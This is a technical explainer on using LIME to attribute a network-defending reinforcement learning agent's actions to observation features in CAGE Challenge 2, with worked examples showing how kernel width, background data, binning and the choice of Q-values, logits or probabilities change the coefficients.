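# Using LIME to explain which network features drive a reinforcement learning agent's security decisions

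## The defending agent, what it observes and what LIME is asked to explain

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) explains a single output of a machine-learning model without looking inside the model. It makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. The weights show which parts of the input raised or lowered the output. Security researchers have applied LIME to reinforcement learning agents that defend computer networks. These agents are programs that read a description of the machines on a network and decide at each step what to do about an intruder.

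Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. It is a post-hoc method, which means that it explains a finished model without changing it. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such methods with intrinsic ones, where the model is simple enough to understand directly. Because LIME needs only inputs and outputs, someone auditing a network defender can use it without the vendor's source code or training records, and can apply the same procedure to any kind of network. However, the auditor must be able to query the agent at will. A log of past decisions is not enough, because LIME depends on the agent's responses to inputs that never occurred.

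### A defender for a simulated factory

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting, without being told the correct action. At each time step it receives an observation, which is the information available to it about its surroundings, and picks an action. It then receives a number called the reward. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action or into a probability for each action. In most network defenders, the policy is a neural network. An episode is one complete run from a starting position to a final step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode.

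The usual test bed is CAGE Challenge 2 (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), a public competition that Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group announced as open on 1 April 2022. It runs in a simulator called CybORG. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, count more than 35 methods built for it. Foley and colleagues describe the simulated network as that of a manufacturing plant, with 13 hosts in three subnets. The first subnet has five user machines, the second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third has three operational hosts and the operational server, which the plant needs in order to run.

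The attacker starts every episode in control of one user machine, User0, which the defender can never take back. The attacker then follows a fixed program: find hosts, scan one for weaknesses, exploit a weakness, escalate to full (root) control, move on, and finally disrupt the operational server. One version, B-line, has the network layout from the start and goes straight to the server. Another, Meander, works through each subnet before entering the next.

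The defender has 145 actions, according to the organisers' account, *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023). Two need no target. Sleep does nothing, and Monitor looks across the whole network. The other 143 are eleven operations on each of the 13 hosts. Analyse inspects a host closely, and eight decoy operations set up fake services to slow the attacker. Remove evicts an attacker who has only user-level access, while Restore resets the host and works even against root control.

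All the rewards are penalties, so a perfect score is zero. For each time step Kiely and colleagues give the formula

$$R = -0.1\,(H - 1) - S - B - 10\,I$$

where H is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has root access, S is the number of such servers, B is 1 if the defender used Restore, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The "− 1" excuses the defender for User0. Descriptions of the environment differ at the edges. Le and Stadler charge for user-level access as well as root, and they put the penalty for an operational host at 1, where the simulator's extended developer guide has 0.1.

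Suppose the attacker has root on User0, User1 and one enterprise server, and the defender sleeps. The step costs 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Restoring the server costs 1 immediately and saves 1 for every later step on which the attacker stays out. Whether that is a good trade depends on how soon the attacker returns, and also on the decoys, since Restore wipes any that were running on the host. The quantity that captures all this is the Q-value, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards:

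$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

Here s is the observation and γ, a number just below or equal to 1, discounts later rewards.

Two kinds of agent recur in this literature. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for every action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a network that outputs a probability for every action, usually alongside a second network, the critic, that estimates how much reward the agent can expect from the current situation. The thesis *Competitive RL for ACO* describes this arrangement for CybORG.

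### What the 52 bits contain

CybORG keeps a complete record of the simulated network, called the true state. According to *Wrappers*, a page of the official CAGE Challenge documentation, developers should not give this record to the agents, because part of the challenge is to work with limited information as real defenders do. The standard agent instead gets a string of 52 bits, four for each host. According to Foley and colleagues, the first two bits for each host record whether someone has scanned or exploited it, and the last two give the attacker's level of access.

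That account is broadly right, but the documentation differs on some details. Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, set out the code bit by bit and include a fourth access level, "unknown". Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, fixed several bugs in the simulator and wrote the extended developer guide, which is reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* page. The guide lists only five combinations per host, two of which conflict with Sandoval and colleagues' code.

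| Recorded for the host | Code in Sandoval and colleagues | Code in the guide on Ecosyste.ms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0000 | 0000 |
| Scan | 1000 | 1000 |
| Exploit on the last turn | 1101 | 1011 |
| Exploit on an earlier turn | 0001 | 0011 |
| Defender used Remove | 0010 | 0010 |

Either the two descriptions refer to different builds or one of them is wrong. Under Sandoval and colleagues' code, 0011 means that the attacker has root, but in the guide it means only that an exploit happened some turns ago. An analyst using the wrong table would misread a correct LIME attribution, so the code has to come from the exact version of the simulator used to train the agent.

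The access bits are also a guess. According to Sandoval and colleagues, CybORG compares the current connections, processes and files on each host with a baseline from the start of the episode. For instance, a connection to a known malicious port counts as an exploit, which sets the access level to "user". Malicious files set it to "privileged". The defender's actions also change the access level. Restore sets it to "no", and Remove can set it to "unknown" whether or not the removal worked.

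Some attacks never appear in the observation. According to the guide, scans always appear, but most exploits appear only 95% of the time, and Emerson and colleagues found that bugs in the original release lowered the detection rate for certain hosts well below that. Le and Stadler's formal model tracks the attacker's access to each host, the services running there and the services the attacker knows about, which gives roughly 10^39 possible true states. The defender in that model sees one of six values for each of 11 hosts, or about 360 million possible observations. On average, then, a single observation is compatible with roughly 10^30 true states.

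Newer work still has this limit. The defender in *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), a system meant for operational networks, polls every five seconds for the number of alerts on each host, whether the host is up, and whether any trap has fired. Its observations include no field for the attacker's access, not even an inferred one.

LIME can assign weight only to the policy's inputs, which differ even among defenders of the same network. Foley and colleagues trained one agent on the 52 bits, a second on 53 (the extra bit records whether the last action succeeded) and a third on 27 numbers. Le and Stadler's defender simulates many possible true states, keeps those that fit the observations, and feeds the policy one of these at random. LIME could therefore give a large weight to "the attacker has root on Enterprise2" when run on that policy network, even if no sensor had reported this.

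CAGE Challenge 4 changes the inputs again. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues describe five defenders that share a larger network, send each other 8-bit messages and follow a mission whose priorities shift between phases. Most of them receive an observation of size 92, and one that covers several subnets receives an observation of size 210. According to CAGE Challenge's official description, each security zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user hosts. LIME can attribute a decision in this challenge to a teammate's message or the mission phase rather than to any host.

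### Agents that only label traffic

Some systems carry the name "reinforcement learning" but do something much simpler. Larriva-Novo, Pérez Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Categorization Based on Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic. The agent reads one malicious record and picks one of nine attack types. That ends the episode. The records have no order in time, and the chosen label has no effect on which record comes next, so the researchers cut each episode to a single step on purpose: a longer one would have led the algorithm to look for patterns between unrelated records. (The agent did worse than every conventional classifier they tried, and they recommend one of those instead.)

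When each episode has only one step, the Q-value reduces to the immediate reward and the task is effectively classification. Every record has a correct label, so an analyst explaining such an agent can at least check whether the features behind a decision belong to the right kind of attack. The agent's actions also don't affect its input. Neither is true for an agent that defends a network.

In CAGE Challenge 2, the agent's observations depend partly on its own earlier actions. If LIME gives a large weight to Enterprise2's access bits when they are set to "unknown", the agent may be responding to its own Remove action from the previous turn rather than to new evidence of an attacker. The altered copies that LIME needs are also harder to produce than they are for a traffic classifier, because an altered observation has to be one that some sequence of attacks and defences could have produced,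 while an altered traffic record only has to look like a possible record. Success with LIME or related methods on traffic classifiers is therefore weak evidence of how well they work on agents whose actions affect their later observations.

### The question LIME answers

LIME is used to find which input features moved the policy's output for a given observation and action, and in which direction. That output is π(a | s), the probability that the policy gives to action a when it receives observation s, or the corresponding Q-value for a DQN. An explanation is a list of signed numbers, one for each feature.

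Sandoval and colleagues reprint a sample observation in which Enterprise2 shows an exploit and user-level access. Enterprise1, User1 and User3 show user-level access but no current activity, and everything in the operational subnet is quiet. If the policy responds by restoring Enterprise2, LIME might return a large positive weight for the exploit on Enterprise2 and weights near zero for User3. It might also return a negative weight for the access level on Enterprise1, because a compromised Enterprise1 makes the policy more likely to restore that machine instead. These weights depend on comparing the observation with altered copies of it, so a different set of copies can give different weights.

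People who ask for an explanation often want to know whether the action was good. LIME can't show this because it queries only the policy, not the network being defended. One of Foley and colleagues' agents, trained against the B-line attacker, averaged −12.95 per 100-step episode against B-line and −269.64 with the same policy against Meander. If the same observation occurred against both attackers, LIME would return the same weights apart from sampling noise, even though the action might be sensible against one and disastrous against the other.

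An attribution also does not explain why training produced this policy. B-line never touches the three operational hosts, so an agent trained only against B-line would have gained little from learning what their 12 bits mean. LIME could show that those bits carry no weight, but not whether the cause was the choice of attacker or a bug. Emerson and colleagues report that in the original simulator, only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty.

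A LIME explanation also does not establish what the attacker was doing. A large weight on the exploit bits of Enterprise2 shows that the policy responds to those bits, but the bits can be wrong. The simulator also contains ordinary users, whose harmless activity can look suspicious. Even a correct observation is not enough on its own to tell the B-line attacker from Meander, as Foley and colleagues point out. Their defender classifies the attacker as one or the other from the first four steps of the episode, then hands over to an agent trained against that attacker. If LIME is applied only to that agent, it does not explain how the attacker was classified.

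## How LIME fits a simple model around one decision

The formula that LIME fits has to imitate the policy near one observation and still be short enough for a person to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set this up as a minimisation problem. For a defending agent it is

$$\text{explanation}(s) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; L(f, g, w) + \Omega(g)$$

Here s is the observation the agent received, and f is the policy output to explain, such as the probability of restoring Enterprise2. An analyst can use a logit or a Q-value instead, but this changes what the explanation means. g is a member of G, a family of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f near s, w determines what counts as near, and Ω is a penalty that grows as g gets harder to read. The explanation is the g with the lowest sum of L and Ω.

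Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models for G and a weighted squared error for L:

$$g(z') = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z'_1 + \dots + \beta_d z'_d \qquad\qquad L(f,g,w) = \sum_{z} w(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Each z is a perturbed state, and z′ is a simplified record of it, with a 1 for every feature that still has its value from s and a 0 for every feature that has changed. The policy takes z as its input and the surrogate takes z′. There are d features, each with a coefficient β, and β₀ is the intercept. The weight w(z) is 1 for a copy identical to s and shrinks as the copy gets less like s, so the surrogate can be badly wrong about distant states at little cost. (The original paper writes this weight as π, which here would clash with the policy.)

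For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues impose a hard limit by setting Ω to zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity otherwise. A surrogate that used all 52 bits of a CAGE Challenge 2 observation would fit at least as well as one that used ten, but an analyst would have to interpret 52 coefficients.

### The algorithm step by step

Each network observation is a row of named columns, so the relevant version of LIME is the one for tables, often called Tabular LIME.

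1. The analyst picks an observation s and an action.
2. LIME generates perturbed states. It first counts how often each value of each feature occurs in a table of background observations. It then builds each copy one column at a time, drawing a value at random with those frequencies.
3. LIME runs the policy on every copy and records the output f(z).
4. It recodes each feature as 1 ("same as in s") or 0 ("changed"). The original observation becomes a row of ones, which stays in the data.
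5. It weights each row with an exponential kernel, $w(z) = \exp(-D^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where D is the distance between the copy and s, and σ is the kernel width. After the recoding, D² is just the number of changed features.
6. It selects the features that the explanation will include.
7. It fits a ridge regression to those features. Ridge regression minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls the coefficients towards zero.
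8. It returns the coefficients in order of size, together with the intercept, the surrogate's own prediction at s and the weighted R², which is the share of the variation in f that the surrogate reproduces.

A reinforcement learning agent has no fixed training set, so someone has to log observations to build the background table in step 2. Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* for an agent that divides a radar's time between targets. They ran the trained agent in varied conditions and used the states it met to set the size of the perturbations. For a network defender, the log might come from episodes against B-line, Meander or no attacker, and each would give different frequencies.

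Step 2 also differs from the sampling in the original paper, where LIME perturbs an input only by removing things that are present, such as words in a document. That procedure would leave every 0 in the 52 bits unchanged, so a quiet host could never receive a weight. Tabular LIME redraws every column, so "no scan on Enterprise1" can count for or against an action. It also draws each column independently, which can produce states that no real network could be in.

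A policy network outputs a probability for every action at once, so LIME needs only one set of queries to explain them all. It fits a separate surrogate for each action the analyst asks about. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) used LIME's Python package on agents trained by Q-learning to play Pac-Man and to drive on a simulated highway. They treated the choice of action as a classification task and got an explanation for every action, including the ones the agent avoided.

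### What the Python package does by default

Most people who use LIME run the package that Ribeiro maintains, and most of its settings affect the explanation. The values below come from the package's official documentation, except for the ridge penalty, which appears in the fitting code. TensorWatch's `explain_instance_with_data()` is a copy of that code.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Perturbed states | 5,000 |
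| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Continuous features | Four bins, cut at the quartiles of the background data |
| Features in the explanation | At most 10 |
| Feature selection | Add features one at a time if the limit is 6 or fewer; otherwise fit all of them and keep the largest |
| Surrogate | Ridge regression with penalty λ = 1 |
| Output explained | The class with index 1 |

The setting in the last row can mislead people who work with agents, because the package was written for two-class problems, where class 1 is usually the interesting one. If an analyst leaves the setting unchanged with 145 actions, the package explains the action with index 1, regardless of what the agent did. Setting `top_labels=1` makes it explain the action with the highest probability.

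The package also treats every column as continuous unless the analyst lists it as categorical, so the analyst needs to list all 52 bits. By default, an explanation includes at most ten features, so it leaves out at least 42 of the bits. A missing bit may have had a nonzero weight but ranked below the top ten.

The effect of a given kernel width depends on the formula. *lime tabular*, a copy of the package's source code, takes the square root of the exponential, which gives the 2 in the denominator in step 5. The original paper's formula doesn't have this 2. With a width of 1, a copy with one changed feature keeps 61% of its weight in the package but only 37% under the paper's formula. Sources also differ on the default width. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a mathematical analysis of the package, gives it as √(0.75d), while the code and documentation give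 0.75√d. For 52 columns, these formulas give widths of 6.24 and 5.41, respectively.

Either way, the default is wide. At 5.41, each changed bit costs a copy less than 2% of its weight. If all 52 bits change, the copy still keeps

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{52}{2 \times 5.41^2}\right) \approx 0.41$$

of the weight of the original. The 0.41 doesn't depend on the number of features, because the default width grows with the square root of d and cancels it out. A state that has nothing in common with the observation therefore always counts for about two-fifths as much as the observation itself.

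Researchers who fit LIME to policies sometimes change these settings. For a state with 16 components, Lu and colleagues used 10,000 samples, a ridge penalty of 0.001 and a kernel width of 2.5 instead of the default 3. Each explanation took 0.42 seconds.

### A worked example with three features

Suppose a defender's decision to restore a server depends on a short observation with three binary features, all equal to 1:

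- x₁: the attacker has access to the server
- x₂: someone has scanned the host
- x₃: the defender's last action succeeded

The policy restores the server with probability 0.9 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, 0.5 if only x₁ is 1, and 0.1 if x₁ is 0. x₃ has no effect. Three features give only eight possible states, so every state can go into the fit once, without sampling. The weight halves with each changed feature, which corresponds to a kernel width of 0.85 in the package's formula.

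| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Weight | Policy's probability of Restore | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.856 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.856 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.589 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.589 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.189 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.078 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.1 | −0.078 |

The coefficients are easy to work out by hand here. Under these weights the three features are uncorrelated, so without a ridge penalty each coefficient is just the weighted average of f over the rows where the feature is unchanged, minus the weighted average over the rows where it has changed. For x₁, the four unchanged rows have a total weight of 2.25, of which 1.5 falls on rows with probability 0.9 and 0.75 on rows with probability 0.5. Their average is

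$$\frac{1.5 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5}{2.25} = 0.767$$

All the changed rows have probability 0.1, so β₁ = 0.767 − 0.1 = 0.667. The two averages for x₂ are 0.633 and 0.367, so β₂ = 0.267. The two averages for x₃ are equal, so β₃ = 0.

The weighted average of f over all eight rows is 0.544, and each feature keeps its value in two-thirds of the total weight. The intercept is therefore 0.544 − ⅔(0.667 + 0.267) = −0.078, and the surrogate is

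$$g = -0.078 + 0.667\,x_1 + 0.267\,x_2 + 0\,x_3$$

At the original observation, the simple model predicts 0.856, while the policy gives 0.9. The weighted squared errors add up to 0.0267 and the total weighted variation is 0.413, so R² = 1 − 0.0267/0.413 ≈ 0.94.

By the usual standards that is a good fit, and the explanation is sensible: attacker access matters most, the scan matters somewhat, and the success of the last action doesn't matter. The zero for x₃ is expected, because Garreau and von Luxburg prove that Tabular LIME gives a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the model never uses.

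The surrogate does miss something, though. The policy's rule is exactly

$$f = 0.1 + 0.4\,x_1 + 0.4\,x_1 x_2$$

The scan raises the probability of Restore by 0.4 if the attacker has access and has no effect otherwise. The two features therefore interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A linear surrogate has a single coefficient for x₂, so it must give the scan the same effect in both situations, and 0.267 is a compromise between 0.4 and 0. This compromise also causes the negative probabilities in the last two rows of the table. More samples would not help, because the fit already includes every possible state.

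A different family G could capture the interaction. A decision tree with two splits would reproduce this policy perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues allow trees and rule lists in their definition, but they use linear models and warn that a model can be too non-linear for a linear surrogate even close to s. Adding x₁x₂ to the surrogate as a fourth feature could also capture the interaction, but 52 bits form 1,326 possible pairs, and an explanation that lists products of bits is harder to read.

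### How the choice of neighbourhood changes the coefficients

Halving the weight with each change is a modeling choice and does not follow from the policy. Other weightings give different coefficients, as the table below shows for the same eight states without a ridge penalty.

| Weight kept after each change | β₁ (access) | β₂ (scan) | Intercept | Prediction at s | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
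| 1 (all states count equally) | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.91 |
| 0.74 (package default for three features) | 0.629 | 0.229 | −0.032 | 0.827 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.267 | −0.078 | 0.856 | 0.94 |
| Close to 0 (very narrow kernel) | 0.800 | 0.400 | −0.300 | 0.900 | Close to 1 |

The coefficient for the scan doubles from the top row to the bottom. If q is the share of the weight on states that leave a given feature unchanged, then β₁ = 0.4 + 0.4q and β₂ = 0.4q. A wide kernel puts half the weight on states without attacker access, where the scan has no effect, and this lowers the scan's coefficient. A very narrow kernel leaves only the states that differ from s in a single feature. Each coefficient then equals the drop in probability when that feature alone is removed, which is from 0.9 to 0.1 for access and from 0.9 to 0.5 for the scan. If the features are binary, an analyst who wants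 only these differences can skip the regression and query the policy once for each feature.

These rows measure different things, so no single row is the correct one. The top row shows how much each feature matters on average across all eight states, while the bottom row shows what would happen if one thing about this observation were different. R² doesn't help much in choosing between the rows because it stays above 0.9 throughout.

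If the policy had no interactions, the choice of width wouldn't matter. For the rule f = 0.1 + 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂, both coefficients would be 0.4 at every width, and Garreau and von Luxburg prove the equivalent result for linear models in general. Analysts can therefore check for interactions without new queries by refitting the surrogate at several widths and looking for coefficients that change by more than sampling noise. Those coefficients probably belong to features that interact with others.

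The weighting can also change a coefficient's sign. Suppose a scan raises the probability of Restore by 0.2 when the attacker has access, but lowers it by 0.3 when the attacker does not, because the agent is then more likely to set up a decoy. The scan's coefficient is −0.05 with equal weights, +0.03 with halving weights, and +0.2 with a very narrow kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar change in a model trained on wine measurements, where one feature's coefficient went from negative to positive as they varied the kernel width.

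An interaction can also lead LIME to give weight to a feature that makes no difference in the observation being explained. In the original three-feature policy, if the attacker does not have access (x₁ = 0) and x₂ and x₃ are still 1, the probability of Restore is 0.1 with or without the scan. LIME with halving weights still gives the scan a coefficient of +0.13, because a third of the total weight falls on copies in which the attacker has access. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) object to LIME on these grounds in *Regional Explanations*. They report that when a model uses one pair of features if a sixth feature is negative and another pair if it is positive, LIME struggles to pick out the pair in use. A defender that follows one routine while the operational server is quiet and another once it is under attack would have the same structure.

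Researchers disagree about how wide the kernel should be. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory, because very small widths make the coefficients vanish and intermediate ones can flip their signs. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, object that the default "cannot be regarded as truly local". They tested LIME at six widths on five public datasets, measuring the root mean squared error between the surrogate's probabilities and the model's. For a neural network trained on wine data with 13 features, the error was 0.06 at a width of 0.1, 0.26 at a width of 1 and 0.50 at the default of about 2.7. A surrogate that always answered 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.50. These datasets contain continuous measurements, so the errors may be quite different for a defender that reads bits, but the three-feature example also suggests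 that error grows with width. *Green LIME* (2025) likewise advises a small width when the model is highly non-linear, and describes the choice as still under discussion.

The case for a narrower kernel seems stronger for security decisions, because someone who asks why the agent restored Enterprise2 at 3 a.m. usually wants to know about that observation, not the average over a log. But there are two practical obstacles.

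The ridge penalty is one of them. With 5,000 samples spread evenly over the eight states and halving weights, a penalty of 1 barely changes the coefficients, which are 0.665 and 0.266 instead of 0.667 and 0.267. (With only the eight rows, the same penalty would cut them to 0.286 and 0.114.) As the kernel narrows, the changed rows lose nearly all their weight and the penalty shrinks the coefficients much more. The coefficient for attacker access is 0.32 at a width of 0.27 and 0.04 at a width of 0.23, but without the penalty it would be 0.80 at both. This is the vanishing that Garreau and von Luxburg warn about. The penalty causes it, so anyone who narrows the kernel should also reduce the penalty.

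The other obstacle is a lack of nearby samples. If each of 52 bits were equally likely to be 0 or 1, the closest of 5,000 perturbed states would typically differ from s in about 13 bits. A narrow kernel can't give weight to neighbours that are not in the sample. Some variants of LIME address these problems automatically. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the variants, lists OptiLIME, which searches for a width that balances fidelity against stability. Shrestha and colleagues sample from the neighbourhood instead of sampling widely and reweighting, and they replace the straight line with a piecewise one that can include interactions. Averaged over their tests, these changes reduced LIME's error by 65%.

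The background log matters as much as the kernel. In the worked example every state appeared once, but the package draws each value as often as it occurs in the log. Signs of an attack are usually rare there. Suppose the attacker has access in 5% of logged observations, someone has scanned the host in 10%, and the last action succeeded in 80%. Only about 25 of 5,000 perturbed states would contain both access and a scan. At the default width, the coefficients fall to 0.45 for access and 0.03 for the scan. An analyst would probably conclude that the scan played no part in the decision, although removing it would cut the probability of Restore from 0.9 to 0.5.

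### How to read a coefficient

Because the output is a probability, each coefficient is a difference between two probabilities. The 0.667 for attacker access means that, among states resembling s, the policy's probability of Restore averages 66.7 percentage points higher when x₁ has its current value than when it doesn't. A coefficient is not a share of the decision, and the coefficients need not add up to 1 or to the policy's output. The intercept is the surrogate's prediction for a state in which every feature has changed. Adding the coefficients to it gives the surrogate's prediction at s, here 0.856.

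The sign of a LIME coefficient shows whether the feature's current value raises or lowers the probability of the action, compared with other values the feature could take. If Enterprise1 shows no scan and LIME gives its scan bit a coefficient of +0.1 for the action Sleep, the absence of a scan favours Sleep, and a scan would count against it. A negative coefficient would mean that the absence of a scan makes Sleep less likely. Tappler and colleagues added up the coefficients from many explanations and used both signs to find which features matter for taking each action and which for avoiding it.

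A binary feature that is "changed" takes its only other value. If a feature has several values, "changed" means a mixture of all the others, weighted by how often each occurs in the background log. Suppose the attacker currently has privileged access, and the probability of Restore depends only on access level: 0.9 for privileged, 0.7 for user, 0.3 for unknown and 0.1 for none.

| Background log | None | Unknown | User | Privileged | Average probability when changed | Coefficient |
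|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly quiet network | 90% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Network under heavy attack | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Both rows use the same policy and observation. In the first row, LIME compares privileged access mainly with no access. In the second, it often compares privileged access with user access, and the policy responds to those two in much the same way. A coefficient for a feature like this is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which log the analyst used.

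The 52-bit observation stores the access level in two bits. If LIME treats them as separate features, it returns two coefficients, neither of which describes the effect of the access level. In Sandoval and colleagues' encoding, changing a single bit turns "privileged" (11) into "user" (01) or "unknown" (10) but never into "none" (00). The solution is to give LIME one column with four values and convert it back into bits just before each query to the policy.

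For continuous features, such as the number of alerts on a host, LIME compares bins by default. If the quartiles of the background data put 7 alerts in a bin that runs from 6 to 11, the coefficient compares "between 6 and 11 alerts" with "fewer than 6 or more than 11". Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, as a result, all observations that fall in the same bin on every feature get the same explanation apart from sampling noise. A host with 6 alerts and one with 11 get the same weight, even if the policy treats them very differently, but the explanation can change abruptly between 11 and 12 alerts.

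Bins can also hide a strong effect. Suppose the probability of Restore rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the number of alerts increases, and alert counts are spread evenly over their range. With four bins, the average probabilities are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. An observation in the third bin gets a coefficient of 0.625 minus the average of the other three, which is +0.17. One in the second bin gets −0.17, although more alerts make Restore more likely in both cases. With five bins, an observation in the middle bin gets exactly 0 because the lower and higher bins cancel out. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this cancellation with a linear model of ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

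An analyst can avoid the problem by turning off binning. Each coefficient is then a slope. Because the package rescales each feature first, the slope gives the change in probability per standard deviation of the feature in the background data. Without binning, the package by default draws its samples around the average of the background data rather than around s. The option `sample_around_instance` centres them on s. Lu and colleagues sampled this way for their radar agent, which outputs the number of seconds to spend tracking each target rather than probabilities. Their coefficients therefore measure how many seconds are added to or taken from a target's tracking time as a feature increases.

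## Choosing which output of the policy to explain

For a classifier, the obvious output to explain with LIME is the probability of the chosen label. A defending agent has several outputs that LIME could explain, and the same feature can count in favour of an action under one and against it under another.

| Output | Question it answers | Agents that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action, as 1 or 0 | Would the agent have acted differently if this feature had been different? | All |
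| Probability of the action | How much more likely does this feature make the action? | PPO agents; DQNs only if the analyst adds a softmax |
| Logit of the action | How far does this feature raise the action's raw score? | PPO agents, if the analyst can read the network's last layer |
| Q-value of the action | How does this feature change the future reward the agent expects from the action? | DQNs |
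| Difference between two actions' scores | Why this action rather than that one? | Both |

A softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A PPO agent's critic is not in the table because it gives one value for the whole observation, which cannot explain a choice between actions.

The 0/1 label needs the least access, since the analyst only has to see the agent's actions. Ribeiro and colleagues allow for it in their definition of f. The Python package rejects a plain list of labels in its classification mode, but it accepts a table with one column per action and a 1 under the chosen action. The action's number is not a usable output, because if an agent switches between action 10 and action 90, the surrogate fits values around 50, which is an unrelated action. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework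 for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, object on similar grounds to studies that used SHAP, a family of attribution methods based on game theory, to explain which discrete action an agent picked.

Q-values, logits and differences need the package's regression mode, which takes one number per state. If an analyst passes 145 Q-values in classification mode, the package warns that they don't sum to 1 but fits them anyway. According to the source code in *lime tabular*, regression mode stores every coefficient twice, under label 1 with the correct sign and under label 0 with the sign reversed. The package's `as_map()` function returns both, so an analyst could use the reversed signs by mistake.

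### Why a Q-value can point the wrong way

Let x be 1 when the attacker has administrator access to a server and 0 otherwise. Suppose a DQN has learned

$$Q(\text{Restore}) = -2 - 8x \qquad\qquad Q(\text{Monitor}) = -1 - 12x$$

The agent monitors when x = 0 and restores when x = 1. For an observation with x = 1, LIME without a ridge penalty gives these coefficients:

| Output explained | Value at x = 0 | Value at x = 1 | Coefficient for access |
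|---|---|---|---|
| Q(Restore) | −2 | −10 | −8 |
| Q(Monitor) | −1 | −13 | −12 |
| Q(Restore) − Q(Monitor) | −1 | 3 | +4 |
| Probability of Restore (softmax) | 0.27 | 0.95 | +0.68 |
| Restore chosen | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Restore's −8 seems to count against restoring, although access is the only reason the agent restores. Access lowers the Q-values of both actions, but it lowers Monitor's more. The value of the best available action falls from −1 to −10, and this drop of 9 does not affect the choice between the two. Relative to that best value, Restore improves by 1 and Monitor gets worse by 3, so Restore's −8 is −9 + 1 and Monitor's −12 is −9 − 3. Subtracting Monitor's Q-value from Restore's removes the −9 and leaves +4.

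An action's Q-value reflects both how bad the situation is and how good that action is compared with the others. In CAGE Challenge 2 every reward is a penalty, so a sign of an attacker will usually lower the Q-values of all 145 actions. An analyst who explains only the chosen action's Q-value could find that LIME gives every sign of an attacker a negative weight, whichever action the agent chose.

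*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in chess. Removing White's queen lowers the value of nearly every white move, so a method based on the change in Q(s, a) marks the queen as important even when it plays no part in the move. The paper's method, SARFA, instead uses the change in a softmax over Q-values, and also gives less weight to features that reorder the other moves. Forty chess players were given 15 puzzles and solved 57% without help, 72% with SARFA's highlights and 25% with highlights based on raw Q-values. The paper's text describes the raw Q-value highlights as marginally better than none, which contradicts its own figures. The softmax may not account for all of SARFA's improvement, since the method also gives less weight to features that reorder other moves.

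The signs can also reverse in a trained agent. Beechey and colleagues studied a small version of Mastermind with a two-letter secret code, each letter A or B. After guessing AA, the agent learned that one letter was in the right place and guessed BA next. That clue had a large positive attribution for the guess BA but a large negative one for the agent's estimate of future reward, because it left two possible codes where a different clue would have left one. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, every position leads to a draw, so all attributions for the estimated reward were zero, even when the agent had to block a winning move. These are Shapley values for the value of a state rather than LIME coefficients for Q(s, a), but the cause is the same.

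Q-values are a poor choice for explaining why the agent acted, but they are still the right output to explain for someone who wants to know what makes it expect heavy losses.

### Logits have an arbitrary shared part

Logits have a similar problem for a different reason. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the observation. Suppose a PPO agent's logits equal the two Q-values above. Adding 20x to both would not change the agent's behavior in any state, but it would change the coefficient for access on Restore's logit from −8 to +12.

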